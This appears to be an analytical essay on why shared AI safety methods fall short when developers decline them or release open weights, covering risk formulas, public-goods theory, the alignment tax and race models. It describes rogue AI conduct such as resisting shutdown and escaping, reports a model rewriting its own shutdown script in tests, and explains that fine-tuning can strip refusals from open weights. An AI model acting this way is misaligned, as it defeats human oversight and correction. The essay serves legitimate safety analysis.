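# Limits of shared AI safety solutions when developers refuse them or release open weights

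## What a shared safety solution is and who has to use it

A shared safety solution is a technical method for making advanced AI systems safe that its inventors offer to all developers, who are free to use it or not. Nobody has such a method yet for systems much more capable than people. If somebody found one and gave it away, it would make a system safe if the developer used it and no later user removed it. Any other system would be as dangerous as before. How much the method reduced the total danger would therefore depend on who builds powerful AI, how many of them use the method, and who can alter a system afterwards.

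### The control problem

The underlying problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. Bostrom (2017) calls this the control problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, and many researchers call much the same thing the alignment problem. The worry is mostly about AI agents, which pursue goals by planning and acting with little supervision. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith lists ways such an agent might act against its makers' wishes, including resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its abilities and trying to escape from the computers it runs on. He calls an AI rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. A "loss of control" is the extreme case, in which rogue systems end up with most of the power and people can no longer correct them.

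Carlsmith sets a fairly modest standard for solving the problem. An actor meets it if it has built superintelligent agents (AI vastly better than people at nearly every kind of thinking task), can safely get them to do their most useful work, and has not lost control along the way. He does not require that the solution last forever or work for every more powerful system that might follow, or that anyone else be safe. Where competition is fierce, he writes, solving the problem in this sense is not "enough on its own". A rogue AI built elsewhere may already be loose. The careful actor may hold too little of the world's power to restrain the careless ones. Or its method may carry too high an alignment tax (the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one) for it to keep up in an ongoing race.

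The case for a shared solution rests on the hope that a reckless developer might change course if others shared better evidence of the danger or techniques that made caution easier. Carlsmith thinks one actor's success could spread this way because almost every developer has reason to avoid losing control of its own AI.

Even if every developer successfully used a shared safety solution, it would not stop people from deliberately using AI to cause harm. Carlsmith imagines a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. If the AI tried to do so, it would not have gone rogue, because it would be doing what its designers intended. If anything, a control method would make matters worse, because the cult's AI would more reliably do what the cult wanted. Bostrom assigns such cases to a separate "political problem" of how to bring about a situation in which the people and institutions that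 advanced AI empowers use it for the common good.

### Local and global solutions

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), Turchin, Denkenberger and Green distinguish local solutions, which affect a single AI, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Training an AI to share human values is a local solution, and so is "boxing" it, which means confining it so that it can't act on the outside world. Turchin and his colleagues observe that researchers have proposed many more local solutions than global ones, and they sort the global ones into four groups by how many advanced AI systems the world ends up with.

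In the "no AI" group, nobody builds the dangerous technology. Governments might ban it or restrict something scarce that it needs, such as computer chip factories (about 200 by the paper's count). Turchin and his co-authors doubt that anyone could enforce a ban without something close to a world government. In the "one AI" group, the first superintelligent system prevents anyone from creating another. They object that an American AI that stopped a Chinese project might be committing an act of war, and that a rival who saw this coming might strike first.

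In one of the other two groups, many AIs might watch one another and jointly suppress any that turned dangerous, much as an immune system suppresses a cancerous cell. In the other, humans might become part of the AI, through brain implants or software copies of human minds, so that they faced no separate machine. A weakness of this arrangement, which the paper takes from Bostrom, is that a more powerful AI might later arise inside the combined system and not need its human parts.

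Turchin and colleagues argue that a local solution that cannot spread cannot determine the course of history, because other AIs with other properties may appear. They say a local solution needs an "external transfer mechanism" to become global, such as an international agreement or dominance, where the first AI built on the solution becomes the only global power and so has no competitors.

They also consider simply sharing safety methods with other teams. They think the team with the best safety theory is unlikely to be the one that builds the first advanced AI, so safety researchers should try to persuade the other teams. Helping others counts as a global solution only "if there are ways to reach all significant AI players". They suggest selling safety as a product or service, with custom adaptation and customer support, which they expect to reach more teams than a published document. They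 think any reasonable AI creator would want it, because a proven method also protects the creator and lets the creator choose the AI's goal. They concede that a creator could use this to give the AI a dangerous and selfish goal.

The paper classifies ideas, several of them speculative, and offers no data on how safety methods spread. Its condition, that a method reaches every significant player, is also too weak to support its conclusion. Players who have the method may still not use it. Their choice depends on how reasonable they are, what they would have to give up to use it, and what they believe about the danger.

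### Which kinds of openness help

Sharing a safety method is one of several forms of openness, and Bostrom does not judge them all the same way. A project can publish its safety techniques, its scientific findings and code, or information about what its systems can do, and it can share one of these while withholding another.

Openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" to him, provided it does not lead to too much openness of the other kinds. One reason he gives is that developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability. They find out fairly quickly whether a system is capable by watching it succeed or fail, but they get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so outside critics can do more good there. He adds that outsiders may be more likely than insiders to work on safety for its own sake, since everyone benefits from it and no single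 firm captures the gain.

He writes that openness about capabilities has a "mixed effect". Governments and the public can prepare better if they know what is coming. But in a simple model he cites, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers who know more about each other's capabilities race harder, and the control problem is less likely to be solved, even when nothing they disclose helps anyone build AI.

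Bostrom's strongest doubts are about sharing code and science. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader has a smaller margin and less room to be careful. In a close race, a team may lose the lead to a less scrupulous one if it stops for six months to do safety work after the rest of the system is complete. Only a developer far ahead of its rivals could accept a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With enough competitors near the front, Bostrom expects at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

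He describes the analysis as tentative, and it is an argument from incentives rather than a finding about how laboratories behave. If it holds, though, it also limits what can be gained from sharing safety methods, which he views favourably. If a method adds six months to a project, publishing it lets other developers read about it, but using it still delays them by six months. The condition about spillover may also be hard to meet. A technique that makes an AI reliably do what its maker wants also makes it a better product, and Turchin and colleagues count on that to persuade developers to adopt it. So a safety method attractive enough to spread unaided might well speed up the race too.

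### Weights, fine-tuning and open models

Whether a safeguard lasts depends on where it is placed. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, so everything the model has learned is stored in them.

Copying the weights costs far less than producing them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips to train. The finished file is about 61 gigabytes, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on a single high-end processor.

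Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small amount of chosen data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a general model further on radiological images to make it better at reading them. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a raw model helpful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Somebody who holds the weights can use the same technique to teach the model to comply with those requests.

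A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, but only on the developer's machines and terms. An open-weight model is one that anybody may download, run and alter. Its training data and code often stay private, so it may not be fully open source. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from no outside access to full publication of weights, data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the publication of the weights, because people can then copy, modify and share the model without the developer's knowledge or control. Even if the website hosting the file takes it down, copies remain on other people's computers.

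There are still good reasons to publish weights. Bengio and colleagues mention that it lets outsiders do research, gives people access to models they couldn't afford to train, and helps protect privacy, since users who run a model on their own computers don't have to send sensitive data to a company.

### Where the safeguards sit

Developers protect today's models with four main kinds of safeguard. Two of them are part of the weights.

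The most common safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer rewards refusals during fine-tuning, and this behavior becomes part of the model's parameters. Another is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological information before training and teaching the model to refuse afterwards.

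A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still know how. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them, so a little more training can bring them back. If a model never saw the material, it has no such knowledge to recover, though someone could still try to teach it.

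Outside filters are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. They run alongside the model on the developer's servers. A developer can publish filters with the weights, but a user who has the model can easily switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

The remaining kind is monitoring, with the power to ban accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because every request passed through its systems, whereas people running a downloaded model have no account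 for the developer to close.

A recent test of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives some idea of how much safeguards outside the model can matter. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters running. This was one behaviour in one evaluation, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. But anyone who downloads such a model gets it without the provider's guardrails. About a week later, on December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for its hosted service and its downloadable weights.

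Most of these safeguards exist to stop users from doing harm with a model. They do not solve the control problem, and a shared solution would have to do much more. But a solution that worked by training would still be in the weights, which fine-tuning can change, and one that supervised the AI from outside would be in software that the person running the AI can leave out.

### Declining the solution and removing it

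The world's safety depends on coverage, the share of dangerously capable AI systems that run with the solution. Bengio and colleagues write of safeguards in general that even effective ones do not ensure safety by themselves, because adoption varies between developers and settings.

A non-adopter is a developer who could use the shared solution and does not. It may think the method costs too much or not believe that the danger is real, so its refusal need not be malicious. Turchin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that very roughly a hundred teams were working on AI, with around ten large companies doing most of the research. If that were still true, there would be fairly few developers to persuade, but a refusal by even one leading developer could matter a great deal.

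Users may also remove the solution after release, even if the developer adopted it in good faith. OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the published model to get past its refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Far more users than developers are in a position to remove a solution. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Many of those will be repeat or automated downloads, and few of the remaining users will want to do harm, but none of them needs the developer's permission to change the model. Theft would expose a closed model to the same changes, though its developer would not have chosen to take that risk.

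## How much risk remains when adoption is partial

### Survival as a repeated gamble

If any one of several projects could cause a catastrophe, the world is safe only if every project avoids causing one. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, applies this to AI projects that might set off a fast takeoff. This is a jump to far beyond human ability that happens too quickly for people to correct a mistake. Dewey argues that if each project carries some risk of wiping out humanity this way, our chances of survival decay exponentially until something ends the period of risk. At 5% per project, for example, the chance of surviving them all drops below one half at the fourteenth project.

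Finding a way to build AI safely would not necessarily end that period, because many projects may be "unable or unwilling" to make the investments robust safety requires. Dewey names four kinds of strategy that plausibly could end it. Governments could coordinate internationally to restrict or take over dangerous projects. Somebody could build a sovereign AI, which would act on its own authority to prevent catastrophes. What he calls an AI-empowered project could keep control of its AI and use it to gain enough power to stop the others. Or some other technology could give its owner a similarly decisive advantage. Unlike publishing a safety method, all four could constrain projects that refuse to use it.

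A year earlier, in the slides for his talk *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) listed safety engineering as one option alongside regulation and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance. He thought a complete solution was probably too hard to plan at that stage. He suggested working instead to make future people better informed about the risks, better able to coordinate, and more knowledgeable about technical safety. A shared solution would mostly supply the technical knowledge.

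### Eight adopters and two non-adopters

Suppose that *a* projects adopt the shared solution and each then has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, while *u* non-adopters each have a larger chance *p*. Let *d* be the chance that safe systems stop a non-adopter's AI before it does catastrophic harm. If the projects' failures are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

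total risk = 1 − (1 − q)^a × (1 − p(1 − d))^u

People disagree widely about the size of *d*. Setting it to zero shows what happens if safe systems are harmless themselves but give no protection against other developers' systems.

If ten projects each carry a 5% risk (an invented figure), their combined risk is 40%. If eight of them adopt a method that cuts each one's risk to 0.5%, the combined risk falls to 13.3%. Even if the method eliminated the risk from those eight, the other two would leave a combined risk of 9.75%.

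| Projects that adopt, out of ten | Total risk if adopters keep a 0.5% risk | Total risk if the method is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 24.5% | 22.6% |
| 8 | 13.3% | 9.75% |
| 9 | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0% |

An imperfect method that all ten projects use leaves about half as much risk as a perfect one that only eight use. Once eight projects have adopted the imperfect method, persuading one of the other two to adopt it reduces risk slightly more than removing all the method's remaining flaws. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) similarly argues that even if OpenAI mitigated all the risks of its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous ones.

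Hazards make it easier to see where the remaining risk comes from because, unlike probabilities, they can be added together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines the hazard as the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^−H, so a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%.

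In the example, each non-adopter contributes a hazard of about 0.051 and each adopter about 0.005, so the two non-adopters account for 72% of the remaining hazard. If all projects start out equally dangerous, the share of the total hazard that the method removes is its coverage multiplied by its effectiveness. At 80% coverage, even a perfectly effective method would remove only 80% of the hazard.

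### Ten years of the same gamble

Risk accumulates as developers train new models. Suppose the two non-adopters each train one new system a year, each with an independent 5% risk of catastrophe. Over ten years, their systems alone create a 64% chance of catastrophe, the same as twenty non-adopters each training one system.

Risk also accumulates over time for projects that adopt the method. If all ten projects used the imperfect method and each ran a 0.5% risk every year, their combined risk over a decade would be 39%, almost the same as in a single year without it. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that this applies to aligned systems in general, since even rare failures can add up to substantial risk at a large scale.

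These figures depend heavily on the risk staying constant from year to year, and it might not. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A non-adopter that ran the same model for ten years would face state hazard throughout but no new step hazard. In Gan's model, safety research also builds up knowledge that protects later, stronger models, so the hazard at a given level of ability falls as that knowledge grows.

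If the two non-adopters' hazard halved every year, their total risk over ten years would be 18.5% instead of 64%, and it would stay below 19% however long they continued. Dewey's period of risk could therefore end gradually, without a treaty or a dominant AI, if the danger shrank fast enough. But Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The non-adopters would also have to use what others learned, which they declined to do.

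### Weakest links, sums and best shots

Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that everybody benefits from it whether or not they contributed to it. Economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody, and under the best-shot rule, the largest one does.

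In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the rules with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the total work its builders put in. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the least diligent builder's section matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts, one good builder is enough.

Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot public good, because one team can find it and share it with the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fundamental advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) might work this way. The paper also describes a weakest-link side to AI safety, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, much as a disease that starts in one country can spread to others.

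When *d* is zero and risk is measured as hazard, the formula follows the ordinary summation rule. Every project's caution helps, and the most dangerous projects matter most. If one project were far more dangerous than all the others combined, the situation would be close to a weakest link. If *d* were near one, the situation would be closer to a best shot, because a single developer with a safe and powerful enough system could protect everyone. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extremes and analyses the "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases in between.

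The rule also affects people's incentives. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because when the weakest effort counts, anyone who shirks lowers the result for themselves too. Contributions fall short by more under the best-shot rule than under summation, because when only the best effort counts, everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules.

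A developer that causes a global catastrophe suffers from it along with everyone else, which gives it some reason to be careful, but Varian's analysis shows the limits of this incentive. In his model, each person chooses an effort *x* to maximise v × P(lowest effort) − c × x, where *v* is the value of a working system to that person, *c* is the cost of effort, and P is the probability that the system works. Nobody gains by doing more than the least diligent person, so reliability can be no higher than the level preferred by whoever has the lowest ratio of *v* to *c*. If new members vary in their costs, a larger group tends to be less reliable, whereas under the summation rule it tends to be more reliable. This is because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very low ratio, and that person limits reliability only when the lowest effort determines it.

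A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary sees almost no benefit in taking precautions. Under a strict weakest-link rule, that developer would determine the level of safety for the whole world, and the others would have no selfish reason to maintain their own precautions. Under summation, an adopter's precautions still reduce the total risk whatever the non-adopters do, though the reduction may be smaller than hoped. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds, in a model of competing labs, that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

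### Non-adopters who are weaker or later

In the examples so far, every non-adopter is as dangerous as the leading developers were before they adopted the method. Real non-adopters may have less money, fewer chips and weaker models. If each of the two non-adopters in the original example carried a 1% risk instead of 5%, the total risk would be 5.8%, most of it from the eight adopters. Improving the method would then reduce the total more than persuading the last two projects to use it.

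However, a project that is weak today may be strong later. Gan's paper on risk ceilings uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped advancing, the rival would need about a year to catch up. If those estimates are roughly right, the danger from a non-adopter that is behind is delayed by months. The delay is useful if somebody uses it to persuade the non-adopter, restrain it or prepare defences. Otherwise, *p* rises again as the non-adopter catches up.

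### Failures that come together

The formula multiplies probabilities as if each project's outcome were independent of the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the routes to catastrophe need not be independent or equally likely. Developers who use similar training methods might all succeed or all fail for the same reason.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the standard way of training AI produces systems that turn on their makers, in which case every project without further protection fails, and that otherwise none do. The total risk across ten unprotected projects is then 5%, compared with 40% if their risks were independent. If eight of them adopt protection, the total is still 5%, because the other two will fail in exactly the cases where all ten would have failed. The risk falls only when the last non-adopter joins. Correlation therefore lowers the starting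 risk but makes the non-adopters more important, and in this extreme case the weakest-link rule holds strictly.

Adopters could also fail together if the shared solution had a flaw. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assume that every alignment technique may fail under some conditions. Many researchers therefore favour defence in depth, layering several techniques so that one can catch what another misses. This works much less well if the techniques fail under the same conditions. The same problem would arise worldwide if every developer relied on a single method, since one undiscovered flaw could affect all the supposedly safe systems at once and leave few sound ones to limit the damage.

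The formula also has no term for harm that arises between systems. Großmann argues that individually aligned AI systems can still form a harmful collective, through competition and feedback loops among machines, people and institutions. Researchers have paid little attention to this. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined papers that connect AI safety and AI ethics and found only six that dealt with the idea that individual safety does not guarantee collective safety.

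### If the risk is very small

Nobody knows the size of *p*, and the commonly cited estimates are for the whole world, not one project. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on which of three wordings was used. Other estimates that Leigh mentions range from zero to 20% or more.

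*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates from 272 experts. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more if business continued as usual. The study counted any financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, so its figures are weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

If the total risk were 5%, spread evenly over ten independent projects, each would carry a risk of about 0.5%. A method that cut this tenfold for eight of the projects would bring the total down to 1.4%. Slightly over a quarter of the risk would remain, close to the share with the larger numbers, but the absolute risk would be far smaller. Someone who thinks the total is one in a million could reasonably accept that remaining share. But if the catastrophe were extinction, a 1.4% risk would still amount to more than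 100 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

### Misuse by the people in control

So far, this section has considered only catastrophes that adopters cause by accident. But an owner could also direct an obedient AI to do harm, as Carlsmith's doomsday cult would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that progress on alignment could increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people can rely on an AI to carry out a long plan only if they can control it. Someone with sole control of an obedient AI more capable than humanity could use it to subjugate everyone else.

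They think many existing alignment techniques work in this direction, because they can instil bad goals as well as good ones. They cite constitutional AI, a training method in which a model uses written principles to give feedback on answers. Its inventors acknowledged that the method makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, including harmful ones.

Misuse could raise the total risk considerably. Suppose the shared solution cuts an adopter's accident risk to 0.5% but adds a 1% risk of someone using the AI to cause a catastrophe. With eight adopters and two non-adopters, the total risk is then about 20% instead of 13.3%. Even universal adoption leaves 14%. The method is still much better than nothing in this example, and would be harmful only if it added more misuse risk than the 4.5 percentage points of accident risk it removed.

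*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any intellectual work. It treats misalignment as one of several independent catastrophic risks, so aligning every leading system would remove only that risk. Misuse could happen at many stages, including long after the first AGI systems exist.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that people should stop working on alignment, because they also consider misaligned AI a catastrophic risk. They discuss several ways to reduce misalignment without increasing misuse, or the reverse. A developer could align an AI with the interests of everyone who matters morally, but other people could use the same techniques to retrain the AI to serve their own interests. A developer could also give an AI the goal of resisting misuse, and a very capable AI might be good at it. However,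 many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct and redirect it, and a corrigible AI can be redirected towards bad ends.

The two philosophers are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when users feed it hostile inputs, because it does not lead as directly to misuse. They also favour social measures such as independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm and less racing between developers. They would give these measures more weight than narrowly technical work because the measures could reduce both accidents and misuse.

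### Whether alignment work speeds up the danger

Some critics argue that alignment research brings dangerous AI sooner, because a more obedient AI is also a better product. They think the main danger is the power that advanced AI gives to whoever holds it, such as the power to design a pathogen. In their view, alignment helps companies build powerful AI but does little to stop the most dangerous people from making versions without the safeguards.

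Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar tension, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". For instance, better ways of interpreting what happens inside a model might improve human oversight but also allow more sophisticated and riskier applications.

In the formula, faster development means more projects or more rounds of the gamble. Adopters whose risk had fallen from 5% to 0.5% would have to take about ten times as many gambles to cancel out the improvement. Non-adopters still face a 5% risk each time, so any extra gambles they take push the total risk above its original level. If the boom doubled their number from two to four while the eight adopters stayed the same, the total risk would rise from 13.3% to 21.8%.

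*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) raises a related worry with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls and is hurt more. Similarly, a safety measure might only postpone an AI's failure until the system is more powerful and the failure does more damage. The argument is valid if failure is inevitable and does more damage in more powerful systems. It does not apply to a method that makes failure unlikely, and it is weaker if the delay gives people time to learn how to prevent or survive the failure.

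Defenders of alignment research reply that competition is already driving AI development. If alignment researchers stopped, companies would probably still build powerful systems but would understand less about how to control them. Some add that an aligned AI could help with the wider danger, for example by refusing to develop technologies faster than human institutions can manage them, though that depends on the AI's owners wanting it to refuse.

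Another response is to be selective about which safety work to support. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work, including monitoring tools, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans, is clearly separable from work that makes AI more capable. But they consider technical alignment research still closely tied to capability, and a shared solution to the control problem would have to come largely from that research.

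## Developers who decline because safety costs them

A developer can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still turn down the shared solution because of what it would cost to use. Even if the method is free, the developer would incur the alignment tax again with every new model.

### Forms of the alignment tax

The tax can include extra computing power as well as money, delay and lost performance, according to an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Delay may matter most in a race, but some methods also need a lot of computing power. In AI debate, copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Dung and Mai consider this expensive because it takes several AI agents, many rounds and ultimately a human to pick the winner.

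A developer may also lose customers by refusing what they ask for. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a few days to relax its limits on military use of its model Claude. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company could otherwise lose Pentagon contracts or be labelled a "supply chain risk", and that rivals had already signed broader agreements. Anthropic's limits concerned what people may do with a model, which is separate from the control problem, but a shared solution that made an AI refuse some orders could drive customers away in the same way.

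The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe system. With the maximum tax, making a system safe removes all its usefulness, so a developer must choose between an unsafe AI and no AI. The real tax probably falls somewhere in between, according to the entry, which credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to respond. Companies and governments can find the will to accept the tax and hold a system back until it is safe. Alternatively, researchers can reduce the tax until developers would accept what remains, either by advancing the kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making other kinds easier to align.

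### Measurements on current models

Most measurements cover only lost performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple definition, where Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests:

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026): alignment tax = Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training)

A model whose score fell from 80% to 77% after safety training would have lost three percentage points. A negative loss would mean that the training had improved the model.

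Several experiments have found a positive tax, meaning that models lost some general ability after alignment or safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. The models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. The survey defines the tax as something that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" impose, but two datasets and one model are weak evidence that it is inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety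 and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

A drawback of alignment training is that it sometimes makes models refuse more questions. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares 26 models and defines the tax as the additional share of sensitive questions that a model refuses. The tax was about 25 percentage points for one model with 32 billion parameters. Yet the models were more accurate on the sensitive questions they did answer after alignment training, averaging about 0.66 for the fully trained models against 0.48 for the raw ones. Part of that gain could come from refusing questions they would have got wrong. Among the 17 aligned models of known size, the tax did not reliably rise or fall with size, and the paper attributes the differences mainly to how developers trained the models. If so, a developer could avoid some of the extra refusals by changing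 how it trains its models.

Other methods seem to require little extra work and barely affect performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether adding synthetic text to a model's pretraining data gives it better tendencies from the start. This requires no new algorithm, and the paper reports a "marginal effect" on general capabilities that its authors hope to remove with minor changes. They expect developers to adopt safety techniques more readily when the techniques are simple to implement and don't harm performance.

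RLHF may even be a net benefit to developers, despite the losses that Lin and colleagues measured. A raw model behaves erratically and follows instructions badly. Dung and Mai observe that RLHF makes it more usable at moderate cost. RLHF also stops the model from insulting customers, which companies want whatever they think about catastrophic risk. It is now a standard step in building language models. This is the best evidence that a safety technique can spread without enforcement, although much of RLHF's commercial value comes from training the model to be helpful.

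All these results come from current models and techniques, so they are weak evidence of what developers would have to give up to control systems much more capable than people. Controlling such systems might require a different kind of AI.

### Cheap methods and strong methods

Dung and Mai's comparison of seven alignment techniques gives some reason to expect a strong method to be expensive. They considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail, including AI systems deceiving their trainers, AI systems colluding with one another, and developers being unwilling or unable to pay for the technique.

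RLHF has five of these weaknesses. Two other techniques that demand little of developers have six each: a variant of RLHF in which an AI gives the feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI are among the techniques with the fewest weaknesses, but they demand a lot of developers. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into pieces that weaker AIs can solve, and developers then train a stronger AI on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They think private labs are unlikely to adopt either technique because of the risk of falling behind, and suggest that well-funded public projects might be better placed to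 try.

This is an exploratory argument by two researchers, who did not measure the costs or ask any lab what costs it would accept. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the internal patterns in a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, is an exception to the pattern because it has fairly low costs and only two of the seven weaknesses. Still, if the shared solution resembled Scientist AI, companies probably would not adopt it voluntarily while their rivals sold more capable systems.

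### Trading safety for speed

How much a developer will sacrifice for safety depends on what it stands to lose by doing so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

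Two numbers describe the situation. The first, µ, is high when ability matters much more than cutting corners. The second, enmity (*e*), measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from zero, when the team doesn't care who wins, to one, when the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

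safety level = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that figure is above one. More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level. Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
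|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge increases the danger here because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to neglect safety, whereas teams that know nothing all choose the same moderate level of caution. But when ability and enmity both matter little, teams that know everyone's ability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

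A safety method that slows developers less would reduce the risk in this model. If full safety slows a team half as much, ability matters twice as much by comparison, so µ doubles. For five hostile teams that know everyone's ability, the risk falls from 67% to 45%. Halving the enmity has the same effect, which suggests that developers could make up for a slower safety method by caring less about who wins.

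*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explored one way to reduce enmity between competing firms. Firms would promise in advance to give a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If they pledged half and valued those causes as highly as their own success, the effective enmity would halve. The paper found that firms would often gain from joining, especially when the race was most dangerous. However, in its version the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would block it.

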